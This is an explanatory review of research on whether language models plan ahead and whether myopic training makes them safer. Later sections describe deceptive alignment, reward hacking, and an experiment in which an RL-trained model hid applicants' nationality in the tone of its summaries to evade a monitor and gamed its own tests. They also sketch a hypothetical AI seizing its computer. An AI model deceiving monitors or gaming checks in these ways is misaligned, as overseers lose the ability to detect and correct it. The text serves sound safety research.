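Models can also settle on an answer partway through their reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of each answer after every reasoning step in several families of reasoning models. The models often switched in a single step from temporary guesses to one stable answer, well before the reasoning ended. They needed some of their reasoning to reach that answer, but the remaining steps didn't change it. Cutting those steps shortened chains of thought by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

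### Predictions made before the first word of reasoning

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) probed the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they used it to predict six properties of the coming response: its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, the answer to a multiple-choice question, whether that answer would be correct, and whether the model would judge a factual claim correctly. The probes beat chance on all six, even on a different dataset. The researchers also tested length and story animals in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and prediction improved with size within each model family. They conclude that models plan at least part of the response as soon as they have read the prompt.

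Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five small models yes-or-no questions and used a probe at the last token before the reasoning to predict the final answer. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, the AUC was at least 0.988 for every model. On logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most, it was between 0.688 and 0.878. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task rose from 65.4% to 89.6% with reasoning.

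The same holds for actions. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), two reasoning models with 4 and 9 billion parameters had to decide whether to call an external tool such as a search engine. A probe predicted the decision before the first reasoning token with an AUC above 0.9 on two benchmarks. The signal weakened about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end more than 80% of the time, so the models may sometimes have changed their decision while reasoning.

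### Why an early prediction may not be a plan

A probe can predict a model's response from information about the prompt alone, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the model has already planned its response. Models tend to get difficult questions wrong, so a probe that detects difficulty can predict whether an answer will be right without detecting anything about the answer itself. A probe can also predict the length of a reply from the type of request, since a request for an essay gets a longer reply than a request for a date. Some of the tool-use prompts list no tools, or only tools that don't fit the request, and a probe that detects this can predict that the model won't call one.

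The model may also have a default answer that it would give if it had to answer immediately and that its reasoning usually confirms. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a forecasting model gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 67% of test questions. Reasoning mostly made the model more confident in its leading candidate. A chain of thought can still override this default. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers inserted a chain of thought with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, the task where reasoning had helped least.

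Probe results are harder to interpret inside a chain of thought, because the model often names possible answers as it considers them. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained two probes on the hidden state just before a model named a wrong candidate. One predicted the candidate about to appear, and the other predicted the final answer. On an artificial reasoning task, the probes for Qwen3.5-4B identified the upcoming candidate 96.6% of the time and the final answer 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore be detecting only the next word. Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result, but Qwen3-8B gave the opposite one. On MMLU questions, with a probe that could read all the earlier tokens, Qwen3-8B's final answer was much easier to predict than the next candidate. Han and colleagues cannot explain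 the reversal, since the model, the task and the probe all differed. The problem does not affect probes at the end of the prompt, where no answer is about to appear.

Probes can read an intermediate value before the model has settled on an answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, a 2026 study of step-by-step calculation, found that probes could read the carried digits throughout the reasoning, but that when the model was asked directly for the answer, its response usually became consistently correct only near the end.

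### What interventions add

If a representation is a plan, changing it should change both what the model eventually writes and the text leading up to it. The "rabbit" features passed this test. Hanna and Ameisen applied its first half to the story animals studied by Dong and colleagues. They reproduced the probing result, and in Llama 3 8B the probe worked about as well as in the original study. They then used activation patching on pairs of prompts that led to different animals, replacing the last token's states at every layer with those from the other prompt. In every model they tested, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the other prompt's animal, and most kept their original one.

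The stories also did little to prepare for the animal. A typical one introduced "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit many animals. The intervention changed only one token's states, so a plan spread across the prompt could have survived it. But the information the probe had read at that token evidently did not determine the animal.

Steering has given stronger effects for answers and actions. Esakkiraja and colleagues built a steering vector from "tool" and "no tool" states recorded before the reasoning began. At the highest strength, it reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction, while a vector from an unrelated task reversed none. The reasoning often changed to support the new decision. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not, but under steering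 it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Cox and colleagues also reversed many answers by steering, and some models invented false premises to support the new answer, for example that Lionel Messi plays basketball.

These results show that the direction influences the decision and that the written reasoning can change to match that decision. They do not show that the model decides before it reasons, because both teams kept adding the vector while the model wrote. The steering could have affected each step of the reasoning, or the final answer, without any early plan. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this. Their method also had little effect on the one reasoning model they tried. A clearer experiment would change only the states before the first reasoning token and check whether both the reasoning and the answer changed.

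A causal interpretation is easier to support when the choice comes soon after the prompt. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), steering made eight models call a different tool in 56 to 78% of the tool pairs held out for testing. Part of the effect arose before the output layer, so the models choose a tool at least partly before they start to write its name.

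### The range for each kind of task

The distances below show how far in advance researchers could read something. Only the tool decisions and the yes-or-no judgements are also supported by steering results, which are subject to the reservations above.

| What researchers tried to predict | When it becomes readable | Models | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to knowledge questions | At or near the start of the reasoning | Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek-R1 671B | Xu and colleagues; Boppana and colleagues |
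| Simple yes-or-no judgements and tool decisions | Before the reasoning starts | Open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters | Cox and colleagues; Esakkiraja and colleagues |
| Answers to graduate-level science questions | Gradually, as the model reasons | GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek-R1 671B | Boppana and colleagues |
| Results of explicit procedures such as counting | After the last step | Qwen3-32B and a trained 7-billion-parameter model | Xu and colleagues |
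| Exact wording of the reasoning | About two tokens ahead | The trained 7-billion-parameter model | Xu and colleagues |
| Nodes on a route through a graph | Up to four intermediate nodes ahead | Small models trained on the puzzle | Ustaomeroglu and colleagues |

If a model can answer a question without written reasoning, its answer may be readable from its hidden states at the start, even when it writes that answer thousands of tokens later. Nobody has found a hidden state that contains the result in advance, or a detailed plan for reaching it, when the model needs the reasoning. Models can answer more questions without reasoning as they improve, and the largest models in these studies date from 2025. GPT-6 Astra can do far more without writing than they could, so it probably has early answers to many questions that they had to work through. These studies did not test whether it also plans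 its reasoning steps in advance.

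## Why would a model trained to predict only the next token look further ahead?

Pretraining scores a model on one token at a time, but it adds up the scores for a whole text before adjusting the weights. Attention lets later predictions use what the model computed at earlier tokens. A computation that helps predict only later tokens can therefore improve the total score, and training then strengthens it.

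### How a later prediction trains an earlier computation

The score for a single prediction is its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. At position $j$ the model has read tokens 1 to $j$, so

$$\ell_j = -\log P(\text{token } j+1 \mid \text{tokens } 1 \text{ to } j), \qquad L = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j$$

where $L$ is the total loss for a text with $n$ predictions. Training calculates the gradient of $L$, which gives the change in $L$ for a slight increase in each weight. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers $L$.

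The same weights $\theta$ act at every position. To separate their effects, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy, $\theta_i$. That copy affects the loss at position $i$. It also affects every later loss, because attention at later positions reads the hidden states that $\theta_i$ produced. It cannot affect earlier losses. The gradient is therefore a double sum:

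$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j = \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i}_{\text{present terms}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i+1}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j}_{\text{look-ahead terms}}$$

In a look-ahead term, the weights act at one position and the loss falls at a later one. With three predictions there are three terms of each kind:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
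|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights acting at position 1** | present | look-ahead | look-ahead |
| **Weights acting at position 2** | none | present | look-ahead |
| **Weights acting at position 3** | none | none | present |

A text with 1,000 predictions has 1,000 present terms and 499,500 look-ahead terms. But Wu and colleagues found that in Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, the present terms together made up the larger part of the gradient throughout training.

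### A three-token example

Suppose a model reads "Tuna salad contains" and has to predict "salad", "contains" and "fish" in turn, with each word as one token. At "Tuna", it could use some of its capacity to work out that tuna is a fish. This doesn't help it predict "salad", but attention can retrieve the result at "contains", where it helps predict "fish".

Let $s$ be the share of capacity at "Tuna" that goes into this preparation, and suppose that the losses (the numbers are invented) are

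$$\ell_1 = 1 + s^2, \qquad \ell_2 = 1, \qquad \ell_3 = 2 - s$$

The slope of the total loss is then

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \underbrace{2s}_{\text{present}} + \underbrace{0 - 1}_{\text{look-ahead}}$$

At $s = 0$ the slope is −1, so training increases $s$. The increase stops at $s = 0.5$, where raising $s$ slightly further would harm the present prediction as much as it helps the later one.

| Token to predict | Loss at $s = 0$ (probability) | Loss at $s = 0.5$ (probability) |
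|---|---|---|
| "salad" | 1.00 (37%) | 1.25 (29%) |
| "contains" | 1.00 (37%) | 1.00 (37%) |
| "fish" | 2.00 (14%) | 1.50 (22%) |
| All three | 4.00 (1.8%) | 3.75 (2.4%) |

The model has become worse at predicting "salad" and better at predicting the text as a whole. Without the look-ahead terms, the slope would be $2s$ and training would leave $s$ at 0.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Probes can find information about later words in a model's hidden states, but the look-ahead terms need not have put it there. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations:

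- **Pre-caching:** the model computes something at one token only because it will help at later tokens, like "fish" in the example.
- **Breadcrumbs:** the model computes something for the present prediction, and it also happens to help later.

Some of what looks like planning can come from breadcrumbs. To predict "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to anticipate "accountant", because the person who wrote the sentence had that noun in mind. The loss on "an" is enough to train the model to do this. The representation of "accountant" is then already available when the model predicts the noun. So even planning that meets Hanna and Ameisen's strict definition could arise from the present terms alone.

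To measure how much pre-caching contributes, Wu and colleagues trained models without the look-ahead terms, which they call myopic training. Later positions in a myopic model can still read earlier hidden states and learn what to retrieve from them. But the training program treats those states as fixed, so a later loss cannot change how the model computes them. Training of this kind aims for weights $\tilde\theta$ that satisfy

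$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \ldots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

where the last argument is the copy acting at position $i$ and the others are the copies at earlier positions. In other words, the weights are the best ones for the present prediction, given the hidden states that the same weights produced earlier. The myopia gap is the extra loss of the best myopic model compared with the best ordinary one.

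### A task that requires pre-caching

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which preparation should matter a great deal. At each position $n$, a small transformer with two layers reads a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if } z_n = 1 \\ x_n & \text{if } z_n = 0 \end{cases}$$

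No position's output depends on the sine of that position's own number. But if every position computes that sine in the first layer, the second layer only has to add up ten results. Otherwise, the second layer would have to compute all ten sines at once, which is too much for such a small network.

| | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss with ordinary training** | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
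| **Loss with myopic training** | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26 on this scale, so the myopic models learned little. In the ordinary models, probes found each sine in the first layer at its own position. At $p = 0.01$, a given sine goes unused about 90% of the time ($0.99^{10}$), but the ordinary model still learned to compute it.

### In ordinary text, breadcrumbs do most of the work

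The effect was much smaller when they trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of web text.

| Version of GPT-2 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier hidden states | 5.33 |
| Trained only on the present, reading the ordinary model's earlier hidden states | 3.26 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, which means the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on average. Access to earlier hidden states lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so breadcrumbs alone provided 94% of the benefit.

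GPT-2 gives up only a little present accuracy to prepare for later tokens. The small gap alone doesn't establish this, because the ordinary model could lose a lot of present accuracy and gain slightly more back later. The last row of the table gives the result for a separate model that used the ordinary model's preparation and did none of its own. It improved the loss by only 0.02. There is still some trade-off, since the myopic model predicted better than the ordinary one at the start of a text and fell behind as the amount of earlier text grew.

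Pre-caching mattered more when the same architecture learned to multiply. On products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic one 26%. Padding five-digit numbers with extra zeros helped the ordinary model, which suggests it used the positions of those zeros for calculation. The same padding reduced the myopic model's accuracy on the largest products from 39% to 5%.

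Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and myopic training in Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap between the two grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do, and that pre-caching becomes significant in larger ones.

That trend is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result. Training the larger models from scratch would have needed more data, so the researchers further trained existing models that had already learned to pre-cache. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not measure preparation over longer distances. Hanna and Ameisen's experiments give the trend some support, but Maar and colleagues describe planning as universal, even among small models.

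### Shared weights are a third route

A model can also compute something that doesn't help predict the next token, because the same computation is useful elsewhere. In a text that begins "Tuna is a fish", knowing the category helps predict "fish". Training on such texts trains the model to work out the category, and because all positions share the same weights, it may do so in "Tuna salad" too.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) calls this circuit sharing. Myopic training leaves it in place, so it counts as breadcrumbs in experiments with myopic models. The paper splits the gradient for any given hidden state into three parts: a direct part from the next prediction, a pre-cached part that reaches the state from later predictions, and a shared part that does not pass through that state.

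One test used a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model tracks even squares that have no effect on which moves are legal next, though less reliably than the others. For those squares, the direct part had no clear influence (95% interval from −4.69 to 2.74), the pre-cached part had a positive influence (0.55 to 3.05), and the shared part probably had a larger one (2.93 to 9.91).

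Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap is six times as large as GPT-2's in a much smaller model, which seems to contradict the trend with size. A difference in how the two teams blocked the gradient may explain much of this. In the GPT-2 experiment, gradients from a later position could still train the weights that turn earlier hidden states into keys and values for attention. Rofin and colleagues blocked those gradients too, which restricts training more. Probes could read parts of speech about equally well in both kinds of model, but pre-caching contributed more to a feature that tracks how far into a story a passage comes.

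Rofin and colleagues also switched off about 14,600 features in Gemma 2 2B, one at a time, and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Separately, they trained a linear map to predict tokens several positions ahead from a hidden state. The map relied more on features with mainly immediate effects than on features with mainly later effects. They call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis. But the features that help the map predict later tokens may not be the ones the model uses to produce them. The map would also miss a pre-cached result that does not correspond directly to a particular word.

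### Prediction and preparation compete

If every hidden state has to both predict the next token and carry information for later predictions, separating the two jobs should help. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* by adding an extra token after every token of the text. The hidden states at the original tokens serve as long-term memory. The model makes its predictions at the extra tokens, and only nearby later tokens can read the states there.

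This design had a lower loss than an ordinary transformer at all five sizes tested. The improvement grew from 0.042 at 53 million parameters to 0.068 at 1.68 billion. Some of that came from the additional computation, so the researchers also trained a version with the same number of extra tokens in which one set of states did both jobs. Separating the jobs lowered the loss by 0.019 to 0.021 relative to that version at every size. So competition between the two jobs measurably raises the loss, but the effect did not grow with size. It is also close to the 0.02 that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 by a different method.

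The conflict is clear at the start of a text. Many models' inputs begin with a fixed marker that attention heads use as a "sink", a place to direct attention when there is nothing useful to retrieve. Because the marker is always the same, the model can predict the first real word only from how often texts begin with each word. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), the gradient from this nearly pointless prediction interferes with the formation of the sink throughout training. The paper proposes leaving the prediction out of the loss.

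The conflict is stronger in video generators. Many produce a video segment by segment, storing information about each segment for later ones to read. Their training usually blocks the gradient at that store, much as myopic training does. Li and Zhu (2026), in *dKV Forcing*, measured the gradients in a generator trained without this block. On the weights used both to generate the current segment and to store information for later ones, the look-ahead gradient was about as large as the gradient for the current segment and pointed slightly in the opposite direction. Removing the block raised the aesthetic score of one-minute videos from 52.7 to 56.2 but cut their movement score from 76.5 to 38.5. When Li and Zhu gave the storing step some separate weights, the aesthetic score was 59.8 and the movement score was 71.4, although the movement score varied greatly between training runs.

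### When the next-token loss is not enough

The look-ahead terms exist for every text, but they train the model to prepare only if preparation would lower a later loss. During pretraining, later positions have access to the correct earlier tokens. If those tokens make the rest easy to predict, preparing in advance would do little to lower the later losses.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a minimal planning task in which one step is hard and the rest are easy. Although the task is straightforward, both a transformer and Mamba, an architecture without attention, failed to learn it from next-token prediction. Next-token training does not fail on every planning task, because the path-finding models of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did learn to represent later steps.

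Developers can also train a model to look ahead directly, by adding a loss on later tokens. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) proves that, for a simplified transformer on a path-finding task, a loss on the token after next provides a gradient towards planning that the next-token loss does not. *LightMTP* (2026) instead trains the model to predict its own future hidden states, which makes its present ones more informative about later tokens. Monea and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from 2024, among the work that uses multi-token prediction.

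### Looking ahead without a goal

The network that stored sines for later use prepared for outputs up to ten steps away, even though its training rewarded only accurate numbers. Such preparation is therefore no evidence that a model has goals for the world. It doesn't rule out such goals either, since a model with goals would also have reason to look ahead.

During pretraining, the text already exists, so the model's prediction at one token cannot change which tokens come next. In the tuna example, the model can lower its loss by preparing for "fish", but not by steering the sentence towards a word that is easier to predict. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes such training as "consequence-blind", even though it optimises accuracy over the whole sequence. The post adds that training is no longer consequence-blind when the text comes from AI models,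 because a model's outputs can then influence what it trains on.

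## What was myopia supposed to protect against, and what is left of the argument?

Researchers who hoped a myopic model would not scheme were mainly worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model with the wrong goal behaves well during training so that training does not change that goal.

### Why deceptive alignment needs a long view

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) illustrates the problem with a robot on a small grid. The developers want the robot to go to corner A, but the robot wants to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. It gets five runs, and the first two are training. If it goes to B in either of those, the training process replaces its goal with A. Nothing changes its goal in the last three runs. The robot knows all of this. If it went to B in the first run, it would reach B only once, because it would then pursue A. If it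 goes to A in both training runs, it can go to B in the other three, so it pretends to want A during training.

A robot that cared only about the current run would gain nothing by waiting, so it would go to B at once and training would correct it. Myopia therefore makes a wrong goal visible while developers can still change it, though it doesn't give the system the right goal. The paper's first condition for deceptive alignment is an objective that "extends across parameter updates", so that the system cares about what happens after training next changes its weights. The system must also know what training selects it for and expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

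*Open Problems with Myopia*, a post from 2021, gives a simpler version. An agent can press a button that earns it 1 point in this episode (one complete attempt at a task) but makes it lose 10 points in the next. A myopic agent presses the button. An agent that refrains gives up reward now for more reward later, which is the same trade a deceptive agent makes.

In *Partial Agency* (2019), Abram Demski gave a reason to expect ordinary training to produce myopic systems. Suppose a predictor could answer one question slightly worse in a way that made a later question much easier. Training would penalise the parts of the network that gave the worse answer. It would credit the later success to whichever parts produced the later answer, even if they had done nothing to make the question easy. Over time, training would select against the parts that manipulate the questions. Demski's argument was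 about separate training examples. Within a single text, attention does carry credit from later predictions back to computation at earlier tokens, but in pretraining the model cannot change the tokens it has to predict.

### Four claims under one name

People use "myopia" for at least four claims. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes how far ahead a model thinks, how far ahead its objective extends, and whether it accounts for the effects of its own outputs. The paper's discussion of objectives covers both what training gives credit for and the model's own goals. The safety argument depends on keeping those two apart.

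| Claim | Does next-token pretraining satisfy it? | Does planning a rhyme refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The computation does not look ahead | No | Yes |
| Training credit stops at the present token | No | No, but the gradient does |
| The model's objective ignores later results | Unknown | No |
| The model's outputs do not affect its training data | Yes for human text, less clearly for AI-generated text | No |

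Pretraining rewards looking ahead whenever this improves the next prediction. To predict a strong chess player's next move, a model has to consider how the opponent will reply. The planned "rabbit" in Claude's couplet and the "an" before "accountant" show that models look ahead. But the safety argument for myopia never depended on models being unable to do this. A robot that cared only about the current run could still work out what would happen in later runs without caring about it.

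**Training credit.** This claim is false because later losses also train earlier computations. Evidence of planning alone could not have shown this, since breadcrumbs can also lead to planning. Developers could make the claim true by using the kind of myopic training that Wu and colleagues tested. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes informal experiments in which the AI company Conjecture trained models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters this way. Performance dropped minimally in the smallest model and more in larger ones, but the post gives no figures and includes a warning not to treat the experiments as strong evidence.

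The safety argument relies on the claim that the model's objective is myopic. Finding that a model plans a rhyme doesn't settle whether this is true, because a model can look ahead without having a goal. A myopic training process doesn't settle it either. *Partial Agency* points out that a system could give myopic answers on the training set while having less myopic values, and the loss would not reveal the difference as long as its predictions were good.

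In a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, Caspar Oesterheld gives an example of behavior that pretraining does not reward. One part of a model predicts the tenth Fibonacci number, 55. A weaker part then has to predict the eleventh, 89, which is the sum of 55 and the ninth number, 34. The first part could help by writing 55.0000000000034, which hides the 34 in the decimals. This gains nothing in pretraining, because the weaker part's input is the correct 55 from the training text, not the first part's output.

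The post concludes that a model that ignored the effects of its outputs would have no reason to gather resources, resist shutdown or pretend to be aligned as a means to something else. But such a model could still do these things through the text it writes, because it would predict people and characters who seek power. Developers who turn it into an assistant would have to make sure it predicts the right character.

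### Even a myopic objective might not be enough

*Open Problems with Myopia* lists ways in which an agent that values only immediate reward could still behave as if it were planning for later. Suppose that pressing the button still earns 1 point but now costs 10 points to every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is at, and thinks it is past step 1,000 with probability $p$, expects pressing to bring

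$$1 - 10p$$

If $p$ is above 10%, the agent refrains, even though it cares only about its own current reward. A model that is unsure whether it is in training or deployment could behave deceptively for a similar reason.

An agent in the original button game might also reason that its predecessors think the way it does, so if it refrains, they probably refrained too. It would then give up 1 point but avoid losing 10. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, replies that training would remove such cooperation from an AI that seeks reward on the current episode, because cooperating would reduce that reward. This reply is less convincing for a model that behaves well in case it is in training, since it loses no reward by behaving well there.

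A myopic objective can also be dangerous in itself. In a comment on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai imagines a system whose goal is to minimize the number in the memory location that stores its current loss. A capable enough system might output text that exploits a software flaw, take over the computer and overwrite the number. Another commenter thought training was unlikely to produce such a goal, because to represent the goal, the system would first need a complex model of its own computer.

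### Reinforcement learning moves the horizon

Reinforcement learning gives a single score $R$ to a whole response that the model wrote itself. In the simplest version, training follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\text{token } t \mid \text{all tokens before it})\right]$$

where $J$ is the average score of a model with weights $\theta$ and $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. The same $R$ multiplies every term in the sum. If an early token leads to a high score only because of what it makes possible 5,000 tokens later, training still makes that token more likely.

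This reverses the claim about training data, because the model now continues its own text instead of predicting someone else's. Oesterheld's trick with the decimals would now raise the model's score if the weaker part read the number the first part had written and the score depended on the final answer.

The claim about the objective also becomes harder to believe. Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning rewards a model for steering events towards good results later in the episode, so a model that had those results as a goal would do well. That doesn't prove that the model has such a goal, because training could also give it habits that lead to high scores without one.

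But the horizon need not extend past the end of the episode. Redwood Research notes that people normally think of a reward-seeking AI as one that does whatever will earn the most reward at the end of its episode. Like the robot that cares only about the current run, such an AI would have no reason to protect its goals from the next update. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* considers a longer-term objective most plausible when training encourages one, for example because an action in one episode permanently affects later ones.

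A horizon of one episode is much less reassuring than a horizon of one token. If an episode lasts for hours, a coding agent has plenty of time to mislead whoever scores its work, and it could be rewarded for this before the episode ends.

### MONA: short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a way to shorten the horizon again. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model uses one action to set up another and so earns a high score in a way its developers would not want. Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice it, but MONA is meant to work even if they don't notice the hacking.

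At step $i$, an agent in state $s_i$ takes an action $a_i$. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises the present reward plus the rewards expected later:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less. MONA removes the sum and adds an approval score:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

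Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer judges this without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long-term plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in a causal diagram of this setup, the agent has an incentive to influence the state and rewards of the present step but not those of later steps. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it has an incentive to influence all of them.

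A step in MONA can be a whole response with thousands of tokens. Within that response, the model can plan any distance ahead, and training can credit every token for the score. MONA therefore limits only which results training rewards, not planning within the forward pass.

### The loan experiment

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to judge invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first summarised each application. Another copy of the model, acting as monitor, read the summary and penalised any reference to nationality. Gemini then accepted or rejected the loan based on the summary alone, earning 1 point if its decision matched the label in the data and losing 1 otherwise.

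The researchers made cheating worthwhile. The correct label matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and their nationality in all of them, with every Welsh applicant accepted and every English one rejected. A model that ignored nationality could earn at most

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The result was above 0.4 with ordinary reinforcement learning, which let the reward for the decision also train the summary, and about 0.4 with MONA, which trained each step only on its own reward. The monitor detected nothing in either case, and average penalties were below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

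The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had hidden applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described these figures as a favourable ratio of debt to income when the application called her Welsh, but as leaving her very little money when the researchers changed only her nationality to English. Swapping nationalities across the data greatly reduced this model's score but did not change the MONA model's, so only the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was using nationality to decide.

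In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality and still encoded it in the tone. The researchers think Gemini was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding the final decision can teach a model to hide information in its text, but not that the monitor's penalty caused the hiding.

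The source of the approval also matters, because approval based on outcomes brings back the incentive that MONA is supposed to remove. In another version, the researchers passed each summary to a frozen model, which made the loan decision, and used the score as approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model, and the loan decisions again depended on nationality.

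### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA will almost always get less measured reward than one trained normally, because it doesn't maximise total reward. Sometimes the whole difference is reward that the normally trained agent got by cheating. In a programming experiment, Gemini wrote its own tests and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to test a sorting function ten times on the same already sorted list and to submit code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden ones.

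In other cases, MONA does reduce performance. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught it that move, because no human overseer would have approved of it. In a simple grid world, Farquhar and colleagues found that a longer horizon tended to improve performance but led to more reward hacking. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They want it ready for systems whose strategies people can no longer judge.

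MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that fits into one step, such as code that looks up the expected test answers instead of computing them. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer into approving the current step. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough to evaluate, and nobody knows how small that is for very capable systems. MONA removes a reward for multi-step hacking, but it doesn't guarantee that the model won't do it, because earlier training could have given the model a character that leads it to hack.

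The experiments are modest. The two with language models had only two steps each, and the researchers designed both so that cheating would increase the reward. The experiments still show that the horizon of the training objective can change what a model learns when the supervision is otherwise identical.

### Is a limited notion of myopia worth keeping?

The best reason to keep a short horizon is that it may reduce danger even if it doesn't remove it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) compares AIs that pursue whatever makes training select them. An AI that cares only about the return on its current action would usually behave just like one that cares about the whole episode, and would be just as useful, but it might be less likely to try to take over. Short horizons may also arise fairly naturally. Demski argues that learning requires a system to face similar situations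 repeatedly and get feedback, so training tends to favour what works within an episode. On this view, developers should keep the horizon as short as the task allows and treat every extension as a risk that needs justifying.

Critics can answer that training selects behaviour, and that different motives can produce the same behaviour. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run. If it is competent, it will do well in training so that it has influence after deployment, and training will therefore select it. OpenAI made a related distinction in a July 2026 post written with the safety organisation Apollo Research. A model may value its grader's approval as an end in itself, or may want it as a way to avoid modification or gain influence later. Both motives could produce the same scores, and short episodes would not necessarily remove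 the second.

This argument shows that a long-run goal could survive training, but not that training favours it. A model whose only goal is a high score on each episode would do equally well. Which goal a model ends up with may depend on which it happens to acquire first. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a 2026 post from Apollo Research, also distinguishes current forms of reward-seeking from pleasing overseers now for the sake of something later. If that is right, this kind of deception remains mostly a concern about future models.

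Critics can also point out that short-sighted AIs can still do harm. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026), such AIs are often easy to satisfy, so an adversary could recruit them by offering what they want. An AI might also acquire an ambitious goal after deployment, perhaps by chance or because someone gives it an ambitious task, and pass it on through persistent memory. Redwood Research also raises the possibility of retroactive reward, which someone computes and assigns long after the episode. If an AI responded to such reward, its horizon would extend past the episode. These are good reasons not to rely on myopia alone, but they don't make a long horizon any safer, since an AI with long-run goals of its own would have a reason to seek power even without an adversary.

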